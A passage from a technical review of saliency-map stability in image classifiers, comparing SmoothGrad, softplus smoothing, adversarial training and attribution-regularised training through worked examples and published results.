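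In the 2019 trailer-truck photograph, the bright area of the saliency map moved from the truck to a cloud, so a comparison that tolerates shifts of a few pixels would still detect the change. Blanking the cloud in both versions of the photograph would show whether the network had begun to rely on it. If the truck score fell by the same small amount in both, the network would still be recognising the truck without the cloud, and only the gradient would have shifted to the cloud.

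## Can a map be made stable without retraining the model?

Researchers can change how they compute a network's saliency map without changing the network. If the new map is stable and still describes the network correctly, the old method caused at least part of the instability. The usual approach is to smooth the gradient, but researchers disagree about whether a smoothed map still describes the network correctly.

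### Averaging over noisy copies

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the best-known version. Applied to the input gradient, it averages over $n$ copies of an image, each with its own random noise:

$$\phi_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a review, gives the recommended noise level $\sigma$ for SmoothGrad as 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The 2019 attack on the trailer truck changed each pixel by about 3% of that range, so most of SmoothGrad's noisy copies are much further from the original image than the attacked version was.

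According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), SmoothGrad was meant to smooth out gradients that fluctuate from point to point and to recover features whose effect has levelled off. At the usual noise level, it does little for levelled-off features. For example, the function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat above 1, so at $x=2$ a noisy copy has a nonzero gradient only if the noise is below −1. With $\sigma=0.1$, that is ten standard deviations from the mean, so the map stays at zero.

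It does much more for fluctuating gradients. In the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ model, a copy's gradient is $(1,0)$ if its first feature is larger and $(0,1)$ if its second is. The first entry of the averaged map is therefore the probability that the noisy $x_1$ exceeds the noisy $x_2$. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature gives their difference a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt2\approx0.141$. At point A, $(1.00,\,0.99)$, the difference is 0.01, and with $F$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

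$$\phi_{\text{SG}}(A)_1=F\!\left(\frac{0.01}{0.141}\right)\approx0.53$$

The map is about $(0.53,\,0.47)$ at A and $(0.47,\,0.53)$ at B, whereas the plain gradient flips from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The change in the map divided by the change in the input is 5.6, compared with 100 for the plain gradient, and it stays at 5.6 however close together A and B are.

These figures are exact averages. With 50 copies, the random error in each entry would be about 0.07, more than the 0.06 difference between the maps of A and B. Two runs on the same input could then differ more than those two maps do.

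### A correct map of a different function

If $f_\sigma$ is the model's average score over the noisy copies, SmoothGrad with enough copies gives exactly the gradient of $f_\sigma$:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\,f(x+\epsilon),\qquad \phi_{\text{SG}}(x)\to\nabla f_\sigma(x)$$

So the SmoothGrad map accurately describes the local sensitivity of the model's average over a neighbourhood, not of the model itself. In the example, this average, $f_\sigma$, is 6.05 at A and B, while the model's own score is 6.00. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly describes SmoothGrad and related methods as removing fine detail by creating surrogates for the network, at some cost in faithfulness.

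Smoothing limits how fast the gradient can change, a guarantee that a ReLU network's own gradient can't have. If the score never changes faster than $K$ per unit of distance, the gradient of $f_\sigma$ can't change faster than about $0.8K/\sigma$ per unit. For the $\max$ model, $K$ is 1 and the limit is 8, compared with the 5.6 above. Fredrikson, Mardziel and Datta (2020) identify limits of this kind as conditions for robust gradient-based attributions. A steeper network needs more noise to get the same limit.

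More noise also makes the neighbourhood less realistic. If pixel values cannot exceed 1, half of the noisy copies of point A have a first pixel brighter than any real one. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples. The version of SmoothGrad in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* avoids the problem by keeping every copy within the valid range.

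### Rounding off the kinks

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) attacked maps as Ghorbani and colleagues had. One barely visible perturbation turned a map into a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", while the network's output stayed about the same. The paper traces this vulnerability to the geometry of the network's function, derives an upper bound on how much an attacker can change an explanation, and bases its remedies on that bound.

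One remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus when computing the map and leave the trained weights alone:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t)=\frac1\beta\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta t}\big),\qquad \text{slope}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta t}}$$

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while softplus's slope rises gradually between the same values, and more gradually when $\beta$ is smaller. If softplus replaces ReLU in the $\max$ model, giving $x_2+\text{softplus}_\beta(x_1-x_2)$, then with $\beta=10$ the gradient is $(0.525,\,0.475)$ at A and the reverse at B, almost the same as SmoothGrad's. With $\beta=1000$, softplus is so close to ReLU that the gradient still flips between A and B.

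Softplus resembles SmoothGrad because its slope at $t$ equals the probability that $t$ plus random noise from a logistic distribution is positive. Replacing one ReLU with softplus is therefore equivalent to averaging over noise in that unit's input. In a deep network, this averaging happens separately in every hidden unit, so the result isn't exactly an average over nearby images. Unlike SmoothGrad, though, it needs only one backward pass and gives the same map every time.

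This map also describes a different function, since the softplus version of the model scores 6.06 at A. Such differences can add up over the layers of a deep network, so it is worth checking that the softplus network still gives the original label before using its gradient to explain that label.

### Faithful to small changes or to large ones

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues find in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019) that a moderate amount of smoothing makes a map both more stable and more faithful. Tan and Tian reach a nearly opposite conclusion in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (2023). They prove that a robust model's explanations are themselves robust and that smoothing makes other models' explanations more robust, but also that SmoothGrad's explanations may become less faithful as they become more robust. They argue that this trade-off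 holds for any model.

Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness by infidelity. Take a random change $I$, subtract it from the input, and compare the fall in the score that the map predicts with the actual fall:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi,f,x)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better. The changes should be significant ones, such as blanking a square of pixels. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, explain that Tan and Tian's measure, with Gaussian perturbations and Euclidean distance, amounts to gradient matching:

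$$\int\|\phi(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

By this definition the plain gradient is perfect for every model. Smoothing can only leave it as it is, as for a linear model, or make it worse. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* likewise calls SmoothGrad slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient, which is "as local as possible". (Tadesse and colleagues also mention a measure of Tan and Tian's called local accuracy, which compares an explanation's predictions with the function's values, so gradient matching may not be behind all of their results.)

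Gradient matching is a limiting case of infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that if $I$ changes one feature at a time by an amount that shrinks to zero, the map with the lowest infidelity is the input gradient. With other choices of $I$, the lowest-infidelity map corresponds to occlusion or to Shapley values.

At point A, one can raise and lower each feature in turn by a fixed amount and average the squared errors:

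| Change to one feature | Infidelity of plain gradient | Infidelity of SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.0000056 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.060 |

The plain gradient is exact for the small change, and SmoothGrad halves the error for the large one. The two are equally accurate when $x_1$ changes by about 0.019, and SmoothGrad is the better guide to larger changes. Both results hold for the same model at the same point, so much of the disagreement about the drawbacks of smoothing is about how large a change a map should describe.

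If the changes of interest are large, a map that flips between similar inputs is the attribution method's fault, because the map must be wrong for at least one of those inputs. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.5 reduces the score by 0.01 at A and by 0 at B, but the gradient maps predict drops of 0.5 and 0. The predictions differ by 0.5 and the true drops by only 0.01, so at least one map must be off by at least 0.245 (the one at A is off by 0.49). Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

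Tan and Tian's claim that a robust model's explanations are automatically stable also depends on the attribution method and on what "robust" means. The limit of $0.8K/\sigma$ supports the claim for SmoothGrad, because a model whose score changes slowly has a small $K$. The claim fails for the plain gradient if "robust" means that the score changes slowly, as the $\max$ model shows.

### How much smoothing helped in practice

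Yeh and colleagues define a map's sensitivity as its largest change within a given distance of the input. They prove that a smoothed map's sensitivity is at most the original map's average sensitivity in the surrounding region. Smoothing helps most when only a few places are unstable. Around point A, only about 11% of the noisy copies are close enough to the kink for a change of 0.01 per feature to flip their gradient.

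Their theorem on infidelity has more conditions:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi_{\text{smooth}},x)\;\le\;\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\times\text{(average infidelity of the original map around }x)$$

$C_1$ is small if the map's predictions vary much more from place to place than the score's actual responses do. $C_2$ is at most 1 and is small if the original map's errors have different signs at different places and cancel. Yeh and colleagues require $C_1\le1/\sqrt2$, but the bound is useful only if $C_1$ is below 1/4, because the right-hand side is negative above that. For tiny changes, the gradient's predictions vary exactly as much as the responses do, so $C_1$ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. This fits the first row of the table above.

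The experiments smoothed the maps over a cube extending 0.2 in each direction, using 200 samples, and averaged the results over 50 images. In the table, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet maps are gradients multiplied by the input. Infidelity values can't be compared between datasets.

| Dataset | Sensitivity, plain | Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
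| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Smoothing never worsened infidelity or sensitivity, but it greatly improved infidelity only on handwritten digits. The sensitivity figures are the largest changes among 50 random perturbations, so an attacker could probably change the map more.

Yeh and colleagues also computed the map that minimises infidelity when squares of the image are blanked out. As expected from its design, its infidelity was far below that of any smoothed gradient, at 2.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, however, its sensitivity was 1.33, worse than the plain gradient's 1.16. The most faithful map in that comparison was also the least stable, so a more faithful map isn't always more stable.

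A small test with people is less encouraging for SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely only on the picture and another only on the caption. They showed 16 people maps of both networks and asked which half each network used. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, which is no better than guessing. SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than plain gradients (0.38 against 0.55), but this did not help people choose the right half. With the map that minimised infidelity for removing either half, they were right 88% of the time, though that map had the advantage of being designed for the same question they were asked.

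Kiourti and colleagues' low fidelity score for SmoothGrad supports the same conclusion, but results from other work are mixed. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), a stabilising procedure called MeTFA slightly lowered some methods' faithfulness scores on traditional measures but significantly raised them on the paper's own measures, which were designed to be robust. The paper suggests that the original maps may overfit to artifacts and score higher as a result, much as some models are more accurate on clean images but more vulnerable to noise. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* uses a quadratic approximation to the network to derive a trade-off between the accuracy and the robustness of maps. It also reports that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced plausible-looking maps that were irrelevant to the network's score.

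### The constant map

Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity, so optimizing for stability alone would produce a constant map for any model. In the $\max$ example, SmoothGrad approaches such a map as the noise grows. At the point $(1.0,\,0.2)$ the first feature clearly determines the output, and with $\sigma=0.1$ the map is correctly $(1,0)$. With $\sigma=1$ it is $(0.71,\,0.29)$. With $\sigma=10$ it is $(0.52,\,0.48)$, and at that noise level the map would be close to $(0.5,\,0.5)$ for almost any input.

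A faithfulness test at a single input may not reveal this. At point A, for changes of 0.5, the constant map $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and SmoothGrad both have an infidelity of 0.060. At $(1.0,\,0.2)$, however, SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ has essentially no error, while the constant map's infidelity is 0.0625. Only a test on varied inputs shows that the constant map has no information about which feature matters at a given input.

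Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing region on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0 to find the point where smoothing becomes harmful. Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

But a nearly constant map can still be informative. In another of their examples, the score is a staircase that stays within half a point of the average of the two features, while its gradient alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in narrow bands. At $(20,\,11.9)$ the gradient is $(1,0)$ and the score is 16. Raising the second feature to 15.9 raises the score to 18, although the gradient for that feature is 0. Smoothing over a very wide region gives roughly $(0.5,\,0.5)$ everywhere, which correctly predicts the rise of 2. Heavy smoothing works here because the model is almost linear apart from small steps, whereas in the $\max$ model it hides a real difference between inputs.

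### Choosing the balance openly

The noise level is a poor control for the balance between stability and faithfulness, as Tadesse and colleagues show on simple functions. On a sum of cubes, more noise left stability unchanged and only reduced faithfulness. On a sum of exponentials, it could make both worse. The exact averages explain why:

| Function of each feature | Input gradient | SmoothGrad |
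|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | $3x^2$ | $3x^2+3\sigma^2$ |
| $e^x$ | $e^x$ | $e^{\sigma^2/2}\,e^x$ |
| $\sin x$ | $\cos x$ | $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos x$ |

Smoothing adds the same amount to the cube's gradient at every input, so differences between maps stay the same while each map moves away from the true gradient. Smoothing enlarges the differences for the exponential, and it shrinks every map for the sine towards zero, which is another constant map. The earlier limit on the smoothed gradient doesn't rule out the first two cases, because the slopes of the cube and the exponential have no maximum.

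Tadesse and colleagues instead write down the properties they want, give each a weight, and compute the map that does best on the weighted sum. For points A and B, with maps $w_A$ and $w_B$, this amounts to

$$\min_{w_A,\,w_B}\;\|w_A-\nabla f(A)\|^2+\|w_B-\nabla f(B)\|^2+\lambda\,\|w_A-w_B\|^2$$

With $\lambda=0$ the solution is the plain gradient. With $\lambda=1$ the maps are $(0.67,\,0.33)$ and $(0.33,\,0.67)$, and both approach $(0.5,\,0.5)$ as $\lambda$ grows. SmoothGrad's $(0.53,\,0.47)$ corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 8, so choosing $\sigma=0.1$ here implicitly weighted stability about eight times as heavily as faithfulness.

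They compared their method with SmoothGrad, LIME and two earlier ways of balancing properties. One of these mixes existing maps and is limited by the quality of those maps. The other uses a genetic algorithm to produce a collection of good compromises, but doesn't let the user pick a particular one. Their method did best, which is unsurprising because it directly optimises the quantities they used to judge all five. It becomes slow for some combinations of properties.

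The right weights depend on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations and reasoned better about "what if" questions with robust ones. But the weights can't correct a poor faithfulness measure. The objective above uses gradient matching, so putting all the weight on faithfulness returns the plain gradient, which is a poor guide to what the model relies on.

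## Does adversarial training make saliency maps more stable?

Unlike smoothing, adversarial training changes the network and not the formula for the saliency map. In most experiments the maps are more stable afterwards, but the size of the improvement varies, and by one widely used measure the maps get worse.

### The early results

Bansal and colleagues added a large amount of random noise to each of their 1,735 ImageNet images and compared the input gradients before and after. The average rank correlation between the two gradients was about 36 times higher for robust networks than for standard ones. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the standard networks' average was at most about 0.03, which means their pixel rankings after the noise were almost unrelated to those before it. The robust networks were much less accurate, though. ResNet-50 classified 75.6% of clean photographs correctly after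 standard training and 56.3% after adversarial training.

They also found that smoothing can hide the difference between the two kinds of network. As they averaged over more noisy copies, the structural similarity between the standard network's SmoothGrad map and the robust network's plain gradient rose by up to about 1.4 times. A clean, steady map may therefore come from heavy averaging rather than from a network with a steady gradient.

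Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, looked at sparsity, meaning how few pixels carry most of the score. They measured it with the Gini index, which sorts the $d$ absolute scores from smallest to largest and computes

$$G(\phi)=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

A perfectly even map gets 0, and a map with a single bright pixel gets almost 1. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels share the whole score equally, the index is $1-p$.

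Adversarial training raised the average index of integrated-gradients maps by 0.06 on MNIST, 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, and lowered accuracy by 0.8, 4.7 and 0.6 points. Penalizing the absolute size of the network's weights instead never raised the index by more than 0.022 on these datasets. On two tabular datasets, where the model was a logistic regression, the penalty did almost as well as adversarial training.

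These experiments measured sparsity, not how much a map changes under perturbation. On stability, Chalasani and colleagues proved that, for one-layer models, adversarial training has exactly the same loss as training on clean data with an added penalty for unstable integrated gradients. But a one-layer model's gradient never changes direction, while a deep network's can, so the proof is weak evidence about deep networks.

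### Three versions of the same networks

Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity and stability together in 2026. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Imagenette. They trained three versions of each network, one standard, one adversarially trained, and one adversarially trained with an extra smoothing step inside the network. For each dataset, they computed input gradients and integrated gradients on 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

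| Dataset and map | Gini, standard | Gini, robust | ROS, standard | ROS, robust | ROS, robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, input gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, input gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
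| Imagenette, input gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette, integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

(ROS is relative output stability, the change in the map divided by the change in the logits. Lower is more stable.)

The gain in sparsity is large on the two datasets of small images. On CIFAR-10, the input gradient's index rose from 0.49 to 0.68, which is equivalent to going from a score spread evenly over 51% of the pixels to one spread evenly over 32%. On Imagenette, the index hardly changed. The Imagenette network was also barely robust, since it classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about ten points on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

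Bhusal and colleagues tested stability under input noise by comparing each image's saliency map with the map of a noisy copy that kept its label. On all three datasets, the maps deteriorated more slowly for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones, which agrees with Bansal and colleagues' result.

Relative output stability, by contrast, worsened in all six rows. For input gradients, its value rose by 19% on Fashion-MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on Imagenette. For integrated gradients, it rose by 27%, 5% and 1%. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that robust networks' explanations can fluctuate even when the logits barely change.

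The same numbers could arise even if the robust networks' maps fluctuated less than the standard networks' maps. Suppose a perturbation changes a standard network's map by 1.0 in relative terms and its logits by 0.4, which gives a ROS of 2.5. If adversarial training cuts the change in the map to 0.3 and the change in the logits to 0.1, ROS rises to 3, although the map is more than three times steadier. Adversarial training aims to make the outputs respond less to perturbations, so we would expect the denominator to shrink.

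Sparsity can also raise ROS, because the measure divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original score. If a two-pixel map is $(1,\,0.5)$ and both scores change by 0.01, the relative changes are 0.01 and 0.02. If the map is $(1,\,0.001)$, the same change gives 0.01 and 10, and the sparser map looks more than 400 times less stable. Reporting the changes in the map and the logits separately would show how much of the trade-off is real. Without those figures, the noise test is better evidence of whether the map itself is stable, though it used random noise rather than an attack.

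### Smoothing inside the network

To repair the loss of output stability, Bhusal and colleagues put a filter after the network's first block of layers. A block produces a set of feature maps $A$, which are grids of activations, one per detector. The filter $\mathcal G_\sigma$ blurs each grid slightly, a small learned layer remixes the blurred grids, and the network adds the result to the original:

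$$\text{SmoothBlock}(A)=A+\text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

Unlike SmoothGrad, this method changes the network, which trains with the filter in place. The blurring is meant to remove rapid variation in the activations before it reaches the gradient.

The filter improved ROS in every row of the table, but never enough to match the standard network, and for the input gradient on CIFAR-10 the improvement was only 0.01. Changing the filter's placement also made little difference. With the filter placed after the second or third block of the CIFAR-10 network, ROS was 0.23 or 0.24 above the standard network's, slightly worse than the 0.22 difference for adversarial training without a filter. On Imagenette, the filter also lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 66.6%.

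Bhusal and colleagues do not report the spread of any of these averages, but one of their side experiments gives a rough idea of it. By their formula, the Gaussian filter has a $\sigma$ of about 5 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image, but it covers only 3 by 3 pixels. Its nine weights are therefore within 4% of one another, so it is practically the same as the plain averaging filter they tested as an alternative. Yet the two filters gave quite different ROS values for integrated gradients, 8.56 against 10.18 on Fashion-MNIST and 5.59 against 5.03 on Imagenette. Adversarial training had changed the ROS for integrated gradients by 1.93 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.04 on Imagenette.

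Two nearly identical networks can thus differ by about as much as the effect in question, probably because of chance in training. Only the input-gradient increases on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 clearly exceed this variation. All six changes are increases, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they come from only three pairs of networks.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate input-gradient maps from 1 to 5. Each student saw 20 images, with a map from each of the three versions, and didn't know which version had produced which map.

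| | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient to understand the decision" | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the robust networks' maps, but the study doesn't show that these maps helped them, because they never had to answer a question about the network that had a right or wrong answer. They also saw each map once, without the map of a perturbed copy beside it, so their ratings can't reflect stability. The trust ratings are a little worrying, because the networks they trusted more make about twice as many mistakes on clean test images.

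### Why the gradients become sparse

The definition of adversarial training contains nothing about sparse maps. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace the sparsity to the kind of perturbation the attacker may use. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ does best by moving each one in the direction of its slope, which changes the score by about

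$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\nabla f^\top\delta=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f\|_1$$

Here $\|\nabla f\|_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, is the sum of the absolute slopes. Training against this attacker therefore works roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on that sum. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's Euclidean length (an $\ell_2$ attacker), the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient, $\varepsilon\|\nabla f\|_2$.

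A linear model shows why the difference matters. Suppose the first feature is $1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and the second is $0.5$ and $-0.5$. Many pairs of weights give the first class the required score of 1.

| Weights | Score | $\ell_1$ norm | $\ell_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 1.20 | 0.89 |

An $\ell_1$ penalty favours the model that uses only the stronger feature, which gives a gradient map with one bright pixel, while an $\ell_2$ penalty favours the model that uses both features. Among pairs of weights with a score of 1, none has a lower $\ell_1$ penalty than the first model or a lower $\ell_2$ penalty than the second.

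Chalasani and colleagues had already described how this happens during training. In a one-layer model, they define a feature's strength as its average agreement with the label (1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second in this example). They prove that when the budget $\varepsilon$ exceeds the average strength of a group of features, each step of adversarial training shrinks the group's weights on average, and faster when the gap is larger. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker can move the second feature from 0.5 to −0.1, which points to the wrong class, so a model trained against that attacker does better if it ignores the feature.

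Lunk and colleagues extend the account to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. Their training objective adds two penalties to the usual loss. One, of strength $\varepsilon$, measures how far an attacker can push the score in the wrong direction, and the other, of strength $\lambda$, is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow without limit while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero at the same rate. The best networks then approach (along a subsequence) a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss, and among all such classifiers they approach one that minimises

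$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\big(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x)\big)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient over the data, with $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ as the densities of the two classes. In the second term, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a very wide network can represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\varepsilon$. Where several classifiers fit the data equally well, the penalties determine which one is preferred. In a two-dimensional example, Lunk and colleagues assigned the two labels at random with equal probability in a central square, so that every way of dividing the square is equally accurate. Standard training produced a jagged boundary there. Training against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker produced a boundary parallel to the axes, where the gradient has one nonzero entry, and training against the $\ell_2$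 attacker produced a roughly diagonal one.

The theorem assumes a single hidden layer, two classes and a perfect solution of the training problem, which is far from the networks that people use. Its objective also doesn't match ordinary adversarial training for the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Since the budget shrinks to zero, the theorem doesn't show the effect of raising the budget, and the evidence for that is experimental. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and five random seeds each, and they also examined existing robust versions of ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Larger budgets gave sparser gradients in both cases, and the seeds made almost no difference. As the theory suggests, neither weight decay alone nor training against an $\ell_2$ attacker made the CIFAR-10 gradients sparser.

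These gradients are sparse only in a relative sense. In the ImageNet gradients, most entries were very small, but very few were exactly zero. For a network with one hidden layer trained to distinguish frogs from ships, adversarial training raised the Hoyer index, another sparsity measure that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.12 to 0.20. A list of Gaussian random numbers with as many entries as a CIFAR-10 image also scores about 0.20.

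The theorem is also about sparsity, not stability. The gradient of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, depending on which feature is larger, while the gradient of the average, $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, is always $(0.5,\,0.5)$. Both gradients have an $\ell_1$ norm of 1. If the two features are nearly equal in all the data, both functions classify equally well, and the gradient penalty is the same for a map that flips as for one that never changes. Only the weight-decay term favours the average, because the maximum needs a kink. An $\ell_2$ penalty on the gradient would favour the average by itself, since the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm is 0.71 for the average and 1 for the maximum.

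### The object or the budget?

Lunk and colleagues' experiments give reasons to doubt the common assumption that a sparse map marks the object and leaves out the background. Maps of the same photographs became sparser as the training budget increased, but not when the attacker's limit was in the $\ell_2$ norm. For a picture of a hummingbird, the robust networks' gradients for the wrong classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" also looked sparser and more structured than the standard network's. This is only one picture, but it suggests that a map can be sparse even when the object isn't there.

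The data determine which features are weak, and the budget sets how weak a feature must be before the network drops it. In the linear example, raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.6 removes the second feature from the map even though the images stay the same. The new map is accurate about the new network, which ignores that feature, but it can't show that the feature was unimportant to the standard network or unrelated to the class. On BlockMNIST, the pixels that adversarial training removed from the gradient were irrelevant by design, but with photographs we have no such design to check against.

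A small perturbation budget may be enough to produce much of the effect. Lunk and colleagues' networks with small budgets were about as accurate as the standard ones and already had sparser gradients. Chalasani and colleagues raised the Gini index of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 by 0.08 with a budget of 1.0, presumably one brightness level out of 255. Bhusal and colleagues trained the same type of network with a budget of about 25 levels, which raised the index by 0.10 but lowered accuracy by ten points. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the larger budget seems to have added very little sparsity.

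### Training the map directly

Adversarial training affects the map only as a by-product. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, give a precise account of how weak this control is. Integrated gradients can run from an image $x$ to a nearby image $x'$ instead of from a black baseline, and the attributions then add up to the change in the loss between the two. Chen and colleagues add the size $s$ of these attributions to the training objective:

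$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}s\big(\text{IG}^{\mathcal L}(x,x')\big)\Big]$$

If $s$ is the plain sum and $\lambda=1$, the two loss terms at $x$ cancel and leave ordinary adversarial training. But large attributions can cancel and leave a small sum. If two pixels have attributions of 5 and −4.9, adversarial training penalizes only their sum, 0.1. Chen and colleagues therefore used the sum of the absolute values, which here is 9.9. They called this version IG-NORM, and the version that combines it with adversarial training IG-SUM-NORM.

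They tested the networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' 2019 attack on integrated gradients, so this is the most direct test of fragility in this section. The last column gives the share of top-ranked pixels that stayed top-ranked.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under attack | Top pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| | Adversarial | 73.0% | 46.1% |
| | IG-NORM | 66.0% | 59.2% |
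| | IG-SUM-NORM | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Flower photographs | Standard | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| | Adversarial | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| | IG-NORM | 24.3% | 64.7% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 47.1% | 66.3% |

Adversarial training made the maps harder to attack on all four datasets. The share of top pixels that survived the attack rose from 47% to 63% on MNIST and from 54% to 69% on traffic signs. The gain was smallest on Fashion-MNIST, at 7 points, and largest on the flowers, at 48 points, though the attack still displaced almost half of the top pixels on the flowers. IG-NORM kept more top pixels than adversarial training on all four datasets, although its predictions were easier to attack. So a network with less robust predictions can have steadier maps. By rank correlation, though, IG-NORM did slightly worse than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and the flowers.

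The new penalty was hard to train with. On MNIST, the ordinary loss ended at about 1 while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20, and training became unstable as networks got deeper. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives in the objective, or the architectures, caused these problems.

IG-NORM also doesn't compare the two maps a user would see. Between points A and B of the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ model, with the score in place of the loss, the attributions are −0.005 and 0.005, and their absolute values sum to 0.01. The average of the two features, whose gradient never changes, gives the same sum. With a zero baseline, however, the max model's integrated-gradients maps at A and B are opposites.

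Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, compare the maps themselves. FAR stands for "framework for attributional robustness", and its objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_{x}\Big\{\mathcal L(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon}d\big(S(\tilde x),\,S^T(x)\big)\Big\}$$

where $S$ is any smooth attribution method, $d$ is a measure of difference and $S^T$ is the target, usually the map of the clean image. Their own choice for $d$ runs from 0 for perfectly correlated maps to 1 for perfectly opposed ones, so the flip between A and B gets the maximum penalty.

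In this form, which they call AAT, the loss applies only to clean images, so the network learns stable maps without learning to resist attacks on its label. A second form, AdvAAT, moves the loss inside the maximum and trains for both stability and resistance to these attacks. With $\lambda=0$, AdvAAT is ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, their methods gave more stable integrated gradients than adversarial training, IG-SUM-NORM and a method that aligns the gradient with the image. On CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a reduced ImageNet, the methods did about as well as the best of these. Ivankay and colleagues also found that the stability of a network's maps depended on its random initial weights, so comparing single networks is risky.

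The framework also lets the trainer supply the target map, which Ivankay and colleagues suggest for datasets with known correct explanations. The result could be a better model or a misleading one, depending on who chooses the target. If the target is the image border, the objective is close to the one Heo and colleagues used to make Grad-CAM highlight the border of every image.

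## Why do robust models' gradients resemble the object, and are they more faithful?

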